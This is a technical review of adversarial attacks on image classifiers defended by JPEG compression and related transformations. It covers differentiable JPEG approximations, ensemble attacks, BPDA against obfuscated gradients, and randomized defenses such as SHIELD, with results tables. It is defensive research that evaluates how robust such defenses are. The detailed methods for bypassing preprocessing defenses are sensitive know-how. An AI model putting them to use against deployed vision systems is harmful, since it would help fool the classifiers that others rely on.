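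The table gives the network's accuracy under untargeted attacks, with ε in gray levels. The second column names the model used to compute the gradient. "Plain" is the network without compression, as a static attacker would use it, and "ensemble" is a combination of four models.

| Attack | Gradient from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
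| FGSM, ε = 1 | Plain | 12.2% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | Quality 25 | 59.9% | 51.6% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | Ensemble | 20.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 1 | Plain | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 1 | Quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 1 | Ensemble | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 3 | Plain | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
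| Iterated FGSM, ε = 3 | Quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 3 | Ensemble | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

Against the static one-step attack with ε = 1, JPEG compression at quality 25 kept accuracy at 51.6%, compared with 12.2% for the undefended network. Accuracy under the same defense fell to 22.5% when the attacker took the gradient through the differentiable approximation of JPEG at quality 25, also with one step and ε = 1.

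Iterating made the static attack much stronger against the undefended network but gave it no advantage at quality 50 or 25. It did help the adaptive attack, lowering accuracy at quality 25 from 22.5% to 12.9%. With ε = 3 and a gradient taken through quality 50, accuracy at that quality was 0.6%, almost as low as the 0.2% under the static attack with no defense.

Shin and Song wrote that their images attack a compressed model "just as well as a plain model." That holds for quality 50 at ε = 3. At quality 25 and ε = 1, the defense still had some effect, with accuracy under attack at 12.9%, well above the 1.6% for an undefended network. But compression at that quality greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, to 60.2%.

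### Perturbations that work at only one quality

The attack through quality 25 did little harm at other settings. The undefended network classified 59.9% of the FGSM images correctly, 10.8 percentage points less than with no attack. At quality 75, accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 36.8% under the static attack.

Quantization probably explains this overfitting. For example, the slowest horizontal brightness wave has a quantization step of 22 at quality 25, 11 at quality 50 and 6 at quality 75. An attacker might raise its coefficient from 10 in the clean image to 12.

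| Setting | 10 decodes as | 12 decodes as | Change that reaches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Quality 75 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quality 50 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Quality 25 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

At quality 25, compression multiplies the attacker's change by eleven. The cubic's slope is high here, at 0.62, because 10/22 is close to a half-integer, so an attacker following the gradient selects coefficients like this one. A perturbation made of many such changes has a large effect after compression at the right quality and very little effect without it.

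The attack through quality 50 shows the same pattern. When the defender compressed images at quality 25, accuracy was 45.9%, slightly higher than the 44.2% under the static attack. An attacker who guesses the defender's quality factor wrong may therefore do no better than one who ignores compression.

### Attacking four models at once

To make one image work at several settings, Shin and Song combined the gradients from four models: the network behind JPEG at qualities 25, 50 and 75, and the network without JPEG. If Lᵢ is the loss of model i, the untargeted attack follows

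Σᵢ (1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)) · ∇Lᵢ

A high loss means that the attack already fools a model, so the formula gives that model less weight. With losses of 6, 4, 3 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.16, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.99. Because the exponentials make the largest loss dominate the sum, the formula mostly reduces the weight of the model that the attack fools best and treats the others about equally. Each step needs gradients from four models, which takes roughly four times as much computation.

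The ensemble attack was somewhat weaker at any single quality but worked at all four settings. With iterated FGSM at ε = 3, accuracy was between 1.0% and 10.6% in every case. The advantage over the static attack shrank with a larger perturbation budget because the static attack also did well. At quality 25, one-step FGSM with ε = 9 reduced accuracy to 16.9% with the static attack and 7.9% with the ensemble.

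Shin and Song tested the ensemble only at the JPEG qualities it contained, so their results don't show whether the same images would fool a network behind JPEG at quality 60 or 10. Later attacks addressed the problem of unknown compression settings.

### Targeted attacks and the factor of 691

Static perturbations survived compression much less often when they had to produce one particular wrong label. Shin and Song used iterated FGSM and targeted the class 500 places further on in ImageNet's list. This table gives success rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

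| ε | Gradient from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Plain | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 7 | Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| 7 | Ensemble | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| 9 | Plain | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 9 | Quality 75 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 9 | Ensemble | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

JPEG at quality 25 stopped almost all static targeted attacks. At ε = 7, the ensemble attack raised the success rate from 0.1% to 69.1%, which is the source of the "691×" in the paper's abstract. That factor is imprecise because 0.1% of 1,000 images is a single success, and one more static success would have halved it. At quality 75, the same comparison gives a factor of about nine. For ε = 9 at quality 25, the paper's text gives 89.2% and its table gives 82.9%, apparently because two digits were swapped.

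The ensemble also beat the specialized attacks at the quality each was built for, with 69.1% against 64.5% at quality 25 and 96.3% against 94.6% at quality 75. In the untargeted tests, it had been weaker than a specialized attack. Averaging over four models may smooth out some of the jumps that the cubic approximation leaves in each one. At ε = 7, the ensemble's perturbations also had a slightly larger L2 norm than those of the quality 25 attack (4.41 against 4.11), although the L∞ budget was the same.

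### A blur in place of JPEG

The success of such an attack depends on how closely the approximation matches JPEG. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, tried a much cruder approximation, which did not help their attack. They believed that no differentiable function could model JPEG accurately, although Shin and Song had already published one that worked. Their version converted the image to brightness and color channels, blurred the brightness with a 3 × 3 mean filter and the colors with a 6 × 6 one, and converted the result back. It left out JPEG's division into blocks, cosine transform and quantization.

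They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 gray levels. At JPEG quality 50, a static targeted attack succeeded on 0.2% of the images, and the attack through the blur on 0.3%. At quality 80, the rates were 20.4% and 20.5%. Attacking through the blur did not improve untargeted attacks either. At quality 50, the static attack succeeded on 84.8% of the images and the attack through the blur on 83.5%.

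The same attack method worked when the defense could be copied exactly. Addad and colleagues reproduced a 3 × 3 mean filter as an extra layer of the network, and a targeted attack with a distortion of only 4 gray levels succeeded on 95.4% of the images. Just 3.2% still worked when the defender left the filter out, a weakness they shared with Shin and Song's single-quality images. Using the sum of the losses with and without the filter raised success to 98.4% with the filter and 99.9% without it.

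Like JPEG, a blur weakens fine detail, but it passes a fixed fraction of every change, however small, so its gradient contains no information about JPEG's rounding boundaries. The blur also weakens detail that JPEG at quality 80 mostly keeps, so the attacker was optimizing against a different defense.

### Approximations from data hiding

Researchers who hide messages in images had the same problem with JPEG. They train one network to write a string of bits into a picture as an invisible change, and a second network to read the bits back. The message should survive compression, so training has to pass gradients through JPEG to the first network. They measure the bit error rate, which is the share of bits the second network gets wrong. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

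Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, reasoned that quantization limits how much information each frequency can carry. Their JPEG-Mask keeps the 25 lowest-frequency coefficients of each brightness block and the nine lowest of each color block, and zeroes the rest. JPEG-Drop zeroes coefficients at random, more often where JPEG's quantization is coarser. Zhu and colleagues reported that training with either one made their hidden messages robust to real JPEG at quality 50.

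Later tests were less favorable. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression*, compared both with Shin and Song's approximation and with a method of their own. Their method runs real JPEG, computes the difference between its output and its input, and adds that difference to the image as if it were constant noise. The output is then exactly that of real JPEG, while the gradient passes back as if there had been no compression at all. The bit error rates for 30-bit messages in 128 × 128 images were:

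| JPEG quality in the test | JPEG-Drop | JPEG-Mask | Shin and Song | Real JPEG error as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.33% | 46.23% | 35.68% | 31.22% |
| 25 | 48.50% | 39.48% | 22.00% | 16.75% |
| 50 | 47.62% | 32.77% | 15.85% | 12.63% |
| 75 | 46.75% | 27.22% | 14.03% | 12.41% |
| 90 | 46.08% | 18.57% | 13.81% | 12.00% |

JPEG-Mask has much the same flaw as the blur. It removes the high frequencies but keeps the low ones without rounding them. A network trained on it can hide a message in small changes to low-frequency coefficients, which real JPEG then rounds away.

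Jia, Fang and Zhang (2021), in *MBRS*, observed this kind of overfitting. After training with JPEG-Mask alone, their reader decoded messages well after JPEG-Mask but got 35.65% of the bits wrong after real JPEG at quality 50. When they instead chose randomly among JPEG-Mask, real JPEG and no compression for each small batch of training images, the error fell to 0.0040%. Without JPEG-Mask as an option, it was 0.0084%, so the simulated JPEG had contributed very little.

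An attacker can't copy that solution, because the classifier's weights are fixed and the attacker can change only the image. In data hiding, real JPEG passes no gradient back to the writing network, but the reading network comes after the compression and can learn to read compressed images. A low bit error rate in data hiding therefore does not imply that the same approximation would make a strong attack.

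Comparisons in this literature may also misrepresent Shin and Song's method. Jia and colleagues describe it as x³ for values between −0.5 and 0.5, which matches the original formula, and as x for all other values, which leaves them unrounded. For a coefficient of 1.25, this simplified version gives 1.25 with a slope of 1, while the original gives 1.016 with a slope of 0.19. The simplified version still beat JPEG-Mask under strong compression in Jia's tests. When training also included real JPEG at quality 50, the bit error at quality 30 was 0.33% with the simplified version and 4.13% with JPEG-Mask.

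### A closer copy makes a slightly stronger attack

*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) added differentiable versions of three operations that earlier approximations had left out. Shin and Song had not rounded the scaled quantization table to whole numbers, so a step that real JPEG sets to 6 at quality 75 was 5.5 in their version. They also had not capped the table's entries at 255 or clipped the decoded pixels to the range from 0 to 255. Reich and colleagues' clipping keeps a very slight slope outside the permitted range so that the gradient doesn't vanish there.

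They measured closeness to real JPEG by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels more means a tenth of the mean squared error. Their best version improved on the closest earlier one by 3.47 decibels on average and by 9.51 under strong compression. Most of the advantage at very low quality comes from the cap. Without it, the step for a brightness block's average at quality 1 is 800 instead of 255. The largest entry in the standard tables is 121, so the cap only takes effect at qualities below 24. The missing cap therefore made no difference at Shin and Song's qualities of 25, 50 and 75.

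*Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023), a master's thesis that includes this work, measures how much the improvements help an attacker. Reich attacked a ResNet-50 with 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and assumed the attacker knew the defender's quality factor. The final test used OpenCV's real JPEG. The table shows accuracy after ten steps of iterated FGSM, averaged over all qualities from 1 to 99. Accuracy without an attack was 66.83%.

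| Approximation of JPEG | PSNR against real JPEG | Accuracy, ε = 3 | Accuracy, ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier series for rounding | 38.10 dB | 43.44% | 39.59% |
| Exact rounding, slope from a tanh curve | 40.02 dB | 25.30% | 15.03% |
| Shin and Song | 38.71 dB | 15.11% | 6.89% |
| Reich, approximate throughout | 42.60 dB | 14.39% | 6.54% |
| Reich, exact output with approximate slopes | 43.49 dB | 15.02% | 7.22% |

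Reich's approximation came almost 4 decibels closer to real JPEG than Shin and Song's, but attacks using it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more at ε = 3. The difference was largest at qualities from 1 to 10, where accuracy was 7.97% with Reich's approximation and 8.98% with Shin and Song's. Few defenders would choose those qualities, because accuracy on clean images averaged only 33.36% there. At ordinary qualities, Shin and Song's 2017 approximation was already nearly as good for attacking JPEG as Reich's.

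These accuracies are higher than those Shin and Song reported, such as 0.6% at quality 50 with ε = 3. The two experiments used networks with different trained weights and averaged over different qualities, so only comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.

### Why the slope matters more than the output

The weakest attack in Reich's table used the Fourier rounding function from *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021), a method for recovering a camera's raw data from compressed pictures. To isolate the effect of the rounding function, Reich inserted five different ones into the same approximation of JPEG and repeated the iterated attack at ε = 3:

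| Rounding function | PSNR against real JPEG | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 42.60 dB | 14.39% |
| Sigmoid | 42.29 dB | 20.28% |
| Tanh | 38.51 dB | 22.52% |
| Linear | 42.37 dB | 25.69% |
| Fourier | 41.28 dB | 39.53% |

A function's accuracy in reproducing JPEG's output did not reliably predict the strength of the attack. Tanh's output was by far the least accurate, but its attack was much stronger than Fourier's.

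Reich attributes the Fourier function's poor results to its shape, which repeatedly rises and falls. It approximates rounding by

x − Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ sin(2πkx) / (kπ), for k from 1 to 10

At x = 1.25, the earlier example, the Fourier approximation gives 0.984, about as close to the correct value of 1 as the cubic's 1.016. But its slope there is −1, so an attacker who wants a higher decoded coefficient would lower the original one, moving it away from the boundary at 1.5. Neither real rounding nor the cubic ever decreases as its input rises. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) still mentions both the cubic and Fourier methods as options for its JPEG layer.

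The linear function, ⌊x⌉ + 0.1(x − ⌊x⌉), has a slope of 0.1 almost everywhere. Its gradient always points in the right direction but gives every coefficient the same weight, however close it is to a boundary. FGSM uses only the sign of the final gradient, so the constant factor of 0.1 has no effect, and the attack should behave like one that treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. Reich also tested the identity version and got almost the same accuracy, 25.30%. The cubic's 14.39% suggests how much an attacker gains by concentrating on coefficients near a boundary. The thesis compares the 25.30% with 7.22% for exact rounding with the cubic's slope, but elsewhere it reports 7.22% as the result for ε = 9. The matching figure for ε = 3 is 15.02%.

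More recent work on differentiable JPEG has mostly had other aims. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) puts a trainable JPEG layer in front of a classifier to improve its accuracy, and compares its own quantizer with the cubic and with random noise as wide as one quantization step. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) uses soft quantizers derived from probabilistic rounding to find compression settings that suit neural networks. These comparisons don't replace Reich's, because a quantizer that works well for training a network may not give an attacker the best direction.

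*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs personal photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, went back to exact rounding with an identity gradient. To verify that gradients get through, it reports gradient norms between 10⁴ and 10⁹, compared with exactly zero for standard JPEG. But gradients also get through the Fourier function. A better check is to run the finished images through a real JPEG encoder and count how many still fool the network, as Shin and Song did.

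## The claim that non-differentiability protects, and its refutation, 2017 to 2018

Shin and Song had passed gradients through JPEG by approximating its rounding step. In the same year, Guo and colleagues looked for transformations that would be hard for an attacker to differentiate or approximate. They compared five on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

- color-depth reduction to 3 bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75
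- cropping, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random 90 × 90 crops of the image, each enlarged to full size
- total variance minimization, which drops half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with the rest
- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches taken from a database of a million clean ones

They wanted a defense that would still work when the attacker had information about it. They objected that other defenses violated Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

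### Three tests of the same transformations

In the first test, Guo and colleagues computed adversarial images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and transformed them just before classification. The network's accuracy on clean images was 76%. Nearly all of the attacks succeeded without a transformation. Cropping brought accuracy back to between 40% and 60%, and total variance minimization and quilting brought it back to between 30% and 40%. Guo and colleagues plotted the results for JPEG and color depth but gave no numbers, writing only that all the transformations removed part of the attacks' effect.

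For the second test, they trained new networks on transformed images and gave them the same adversarial images. All five defenses improved greatly, and quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. As with the "vaccinated" networks of Das and colleagues, retraining let the network adapt to the transformation's artifacts, but it also replaced the weights the attacker had targeted. The comparison doesn't include a second ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images, which would have separated the two effects.

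The third test attacked the retrained networks themselves. Guo and colleagues found JPEG and color-depth reduction to be "weak defenses," but again gave no figure for either. The other three defenses did better, and this table gives their accuracy at a normalized L2 distance of 0.06.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
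| FGSM | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| CW, L2 | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

An early version of the paper calls these attacks "white-box" and describes an adversary who knows the transformations. The later label, "gray-box," fits the published code better. Guo and colleagues released a script for making adversarial images, in which a "whitebox" attack loads the retrained network but feeds it untransformed pictures. The CW routine accepts settings for cropping, dropped pixels and total variation, so it could partly account for those defenses. The script doesn't apply JPEG or color rounding to the image before it reaches the network. If the experiments used this script, the attacks on those two defenses were static even in the third test.

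That would also help explain why JPEG was a weak defense. At quality 75, compression changes a photograph only slightly, so a gradient computed on the uncompressed image is still close to the gradient for the compressed one. Quilting replaces every patch of the image, so a gradient computed on the original pixels may bear little relation to the image the network receives.

The attacks were also weaker than they could have been at a given budget. Guo and colleagues ran CW with κ = 0, which stops just past the decision boundary, and then multiplied the perturbation by a constant to reach the distance they wanted. An attacker using the larger budget from the start would look for a better direction.

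### The argument for non-differentiable, random defenses

Guo and colleagues concluded that a transformation's strength depends on whether an adversary can incorporate it in the attack. They wrote that median filtering was probably a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through the filter and then run any standard attack. Warren He and colleagues had already done so. Guo and colleagues therefore argued that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable, and also random, so that a perturbation has to work for a range of possible outputs.

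Total variance minimization and quilting are both non-differentiable and random. Quilting chooses patches from a list and cuts them along the best seam, and Guo and colleagues thought this cutting would make gradients difficult even to approximate.

Guo and colleagues' own results suggest that non-differentiability is not sufficient protection. JPEG and color-depth reduction both contain a rounding step with no useful derivative, yet they were the two weak defenses. The group took this as a sign that randomness was "particularly crucial," and ranked the two random methods above deterministic ones such as JPEG. They didn't try an attack that ran the real transformation but used a substitute for the missing derivative.

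### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used that attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They call a defense's gradients obfuscated if following them does not help find an adversarial image. The network may still be as easy to fool as before. Randomness can obfuscate gradients, and so can long chains of computation that make them shrink to nothing or explode. JPEG and color-depth reduction cause "shattered gradients," the paper's term for gradients that are missing or wrong because an operation is non-differentiable or numerically unstable.

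Their method for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the transformation and f the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = g′(x)ᵀ · ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

where g′(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output value of g with respect to every input value. For a rounding step, this matrix is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But ∇f(z) is an ordinary network gradient, and the attacker can compute it at the transformed image without difficulty. Only g′(x) is missing.

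A preprocessing defense is supposed to return nearly the same picture, g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns exactly the same picture, has a slope of 1 for each value with respect to itself and 0 for all the others. Putting that in place of g′(x) gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker compresses the current image with real JPEG, computes the network's gradient at the compressed image, and uses that gradient to update the uncompressed image. The attacker then repeats these steps on the updated image.

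g(x) ≈ x doesn't generally imply g′(x) ≈ 1. Rounding to whole numbers never moves a value by more than a half, but its slope is 0 where the identity's is 1. Rounding matches the identity's slope only on average over longer distances, so if x rises by 10, the rounded value also rises by about 10.

### A worked example

In a simple example, an image has a single value x, which the defense g rounds to the nearest whole number. The classifier receives the rounded value z and has loss z², and the label changes once the loss reaches 9. The attacker starts at x = 1.2 and at each step adds a tenth of the substitute slope, which is 2z at z = g(x).

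| Step | x | g(x) | Loss | True slope | Substitute slope | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3 | 9 | 0 | | label changed |

An attacker who used the true slope would still be at 1.2. The substitute slope is wrong at every step. It predicts that the loss will rise by 0.4 at each of steps 1 and 2, but the loss doesn't change at step 1 and rises by 3 at step 2. Still, the substitute slope always points in the right direction, and x keeps the progress from the steps that didn't change the loss.

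The real rounding matters in the forward pass. Suppose the label changes at a loss of 5 instead of 9. An attacker who left out the rounding could stop at 2.3, where x² is 5.29. The defense would then round 2.3 to 2, which lowers the loss to 4 and restores the original label. With BPDA, the attacker computes the loss of 4 and continues past 2.5. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made attacks on some other defenses many times less effective, or useless. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeats the warning. Shin and Song's cubic had worked in both passes, presumably because its output stays so close to that of real JPEG.

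BPDA can also fail in one dimension. If the loss rose just above z = 1 but was lower at z = 2 than at z = 1, an attacker following the substitute's gradient would push x over the rounding boundary and end up with a lower loss. The method relies on the network's slope at one permitted value to predict how the loss changes at the next, and coarser rounding makes that prediction less likely to be accurate.

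### Why the errors cancel in a large image

The attacker is in a much better position with a real image than in the example, because a real image has many thousands of values. In the 3-bit example from the first section, a perturbation of 8 gray levels left most pixels unchanged after rounding and moved the rest by 36.4. The average change was still 8, as the identity predicts, with a standard deviation of about 15.

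That prediction is very unreliable for a single pixel. But the errors largely cancel across all 150,528 values of an image if the slopes are equally steep, the classifier is linear, and the pixels' positions between boundaries are independent and evenly spread. The total effect on the loss then has a standard deviation of only 0.5% of its mean. Real networks and photographs don't meet these conditions exactly, but the calculation indicates why a slope that is wrong for nearly every pixel can be almost right for the image.

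The slope doesn't need to be very accurate. For a small enough step in direction v, a smooth loss changes by about v · ∇L, where ∇L is its true gradient, so any v less than 90 degrees from ∇L raises the loss. Rounding makes the loss non-smooth, but its average over the pixels' positions behaves much like a smooth loss.

JPEG fits this description less well because it erases small changes to the fine detail of smooth blocks. Under the identity approximation, those changes appear to survive in full, so the attacker wastes part of the perturbation budget on them. Shin and Song's cubic approximation mostly avoids this by giving those changes little weight.

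### The straight-through estimator

Researchers who train networks with rounded weights or activations had used the same substitution for years, calling it the straight-through estimator. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s, whose learning rule treats the function that produces its yes-or-no output as the identity. Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to networks of several layers in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied variants in 2013. Yin and colleagues describe BPDA as similar in spirit.

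They also proved when such a gradient works for a small network with binary activations and normally distributed inputs. Some substitutes, such as the slope of a ramp that is flat below 0 and above 1, correlate positively with the true gradient of the average loss, so following them reduces that loss. The identity has no such guarantee. Its gradient doesn't vanish near certain poor solutions, and in CIFAR-10 experiments it sometimes pushed training away from a good solution to a worse one. An attacker can tolerate such instability by saving the best image found during the search.

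The theory is still incomplete. *PARQ* (2025), a paper on training with rounded weights, describes the existing convergence results as weak and restricted to special cases. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) argues that the estimator's bias, a common complaint, matters little in training because the unrounded weights only accumulate small updates and the finished network never uses them. This argument doesn't apply to attacks, because the attacker submits the unrounded image, and every change to it counts against the perturbation budget.

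For the same reason, the choice of substitute may matter more in an attack than in training. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, proved that a large class of substitutes trains a network almost as the identity does, given suitable changes to the initial weights and learning rate. An attacker can't choose the starting image as freely as initial weights and usually takes few steps, which may be another reason the cubic beat the identity in Reich's attacks on JPEG.

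### The attack on the five transformations

Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses on 1,000 random ImageNet images with Inception v3, which classified 78.0% of the clean images correctly. They gave each image a random target class, which made their attack harder than the untargeted attacks Guo and colleagues used. They used BPDA with the identity function against JPEG, color-depth reduction, total variance minimization and quilting, and averaged gradients over random draws (EOT) against cropping.

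They first confirmed that the defenses worked as described against the original attacks. The strongest defense had kept accuracy above 60% at a normalized L2 distance of 0.01. In the final version of their paper, the new attack succeeded in producing its target label for every image at this distance and lowered the strongest defense's accuracy to 0%. An early version reported an accuracy of 0.5% for a root-mean-square change of 0.007, or about 1.8 gray levels.

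The final text equates the normalized distance of 0.01 with a root-mean-square change of 0.05, which is impossible. The normalized distance is the root-mean-square change divided by the image's own root-mean-square value, and on a scale from 0 to 1 that value can't exceed 1. A change of 0.05 would therefore mean a distance of at least 0.05. The paper's summary table has 0.005, which fits an image with a typical value of 0.5 and amounts to about 1.3 gray levels. (The early version has a similar slip, converting 0.007 to 0.0003.)

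Neither version gives separate figures for JPEG or color-depth reduction. Athalye and colleagues state that they could bypass each of the five defenses individually, but they report accuracy only for the strongest. Guo and colleagues had already ranked JPEG and color-depth reduction as weak and, according to a footnote, had included them and cropping only as baselines. The paper is therefore good evidence against the general argument that non-differentiability protects, but only indirect evidence of how little JPEG itself achieves.

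The same paper does give results for thermometer encoding, a close relative of color-depth reduction. The encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had attacked it on CIFAR-10 with their own method, and accuracy was still 50% with an L∞ budget of about 8 gray levels. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1, which reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

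Thermometer encoding and Guo's transformations were among the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. In slides for a talk later that year, Athalye and colleagues counted nine accepted defenses claimed, without proof, to withstand an informed attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one in part. Athalye and colleagues also insisted that a defender must assume the attacker has read the paper describing the defense.

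### Warning signs

A defender can't always tell that gradients are obfuscated, because the failed attacks look like robustness. Athalye and colleagues list signs that something is wrong, five of them in the final version:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.** An iterated attack can do everything a one-step attack can. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** Access to the defended network should only help. For thermometer encoding combined with training on adversarial images, accuracy was 80% under the inventors' white-box attack but 67% under images made for a different network.
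- **Attacks without a budget don't always succeed.** An attacker who may change everything can turn any image into one of another class. Against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds images with a generative network, an unlimited CW attack had succeeded on at most 30% of the images.
- **Random search finds adversarial images that gradients miss.** They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget.
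- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Success should rise with the permitted distortion, or at least not fall.

Two of these signs appear in the results of Guo and colleagues. With total variance minimization, one-step FGSM lowered accuracy to 31.37%, while two iterative attacks that should be stronger left it higher, at 40.99% for iterated FGSM and 48.41% for CW. In the test with an ordinary network, accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew. That attack was static, however, so the result may only mean that quilting replaced most of what the attacker had added.

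Quilting passes the other checks that the published numbers allow. Iterated attacks on the retrained network did better than FGSM. Attacks made directly against a quilting network cut its accuracy to between 31% and 40%, while images made against the ordinary ResNet-50 left it at 64% to 66%. Guo and colleagues didn't report an unlimited attack or a random search. Quilting still failed against BPDA, so a defense can pass several of these checks and have no real robustness.

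The signs are of little use for JPEG compression and color-depth reduction. They are meant for checking defenses that seem to withstand ordinary attacks, and the paper's curves had already shown both of these to be weak.

### When the substitute is a poor one

A failed BPDA attack doesn't prove much either, since the substitute may be at fault. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) examined such a case in BaRT, a 2019 defense that applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row, from a set that includes JPEG compression and color rounding. Its inventors had evaluated it with BPDA by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and using that network's gradients.

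Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared attacks that used gradients from several sources. Each attack ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 16 gray levels, averaging over the randomness. The table gives robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was about 88%.

| Transformations in the defense | Exact gradients | Identity | Learned imitations | Exact where possible, learned elsewhere |
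|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, some non-differentiable | | 36.49% | 52.32% | 25.24% |
| 21, all differentiable | 26.06% | 41.25% | 65.28% | |

The learned imitations gave by far the weakest attack, weaker even than one that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. With the differentiable set, they made the defense look more than twice as robust as it was. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the imitation depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it couldn't reproduce operations such as cropping that move pixels across the picture. The imitations were also trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones in the attack. And when several transformations are applied in a row, their gradients are multiplied together, so one bad gradient can spoil the result.

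The identity did better, but robust accuracy was still 15 percentage points higher than with exact gradients. The identity suits a single mild operation such as JPEG at quality 75, whose output stays close to the input. An evaluation that uses it for a chain of strong distortions, whose output does not stay close to the input, will overstate the defense's robustness.

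## Redesigned and randomized JPEG defenses, 2018 to 2020

The first adaptive attacks on JPEG exploited the codec's fully predictable output and its finer quantization of low frequencies, where perturbations survive best. From 2018 on, some defenders randomized the codec, following the advice of Guo and colleagues that a strong transformation should be random as well as non-differentiable, while others redesigned the quantization table.

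### SHIELD: a random quality for every block

In *Shield*, published in February 2018, Das and colleagues added a randomized form of JPEG to their ensemble of "vaccinated" networks. SHIELD compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality factor drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. A 299 × 299 image has 38 × 38 = 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so it can be compressed in up to 4¹⁴⁴⁴ ways. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of the four qualities, then classify the result by vote. Das and colleagues expected the high-quality blocks to preserve the subject while the low-quality ones removed the perturbation locally.

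They tested SHIELD with a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives accuracy, with ε in gray levels.

| Defense | Clean | CW, L2 | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 10.29% | 9.78% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.32% | 67.34% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95% | 74.37% | 74.41% | 52.52% | 44.00% |
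| 3 × 3 median | 71.05% | 70.44% | 70.42% | 60.09% | 51.06% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.85% | 71.88% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

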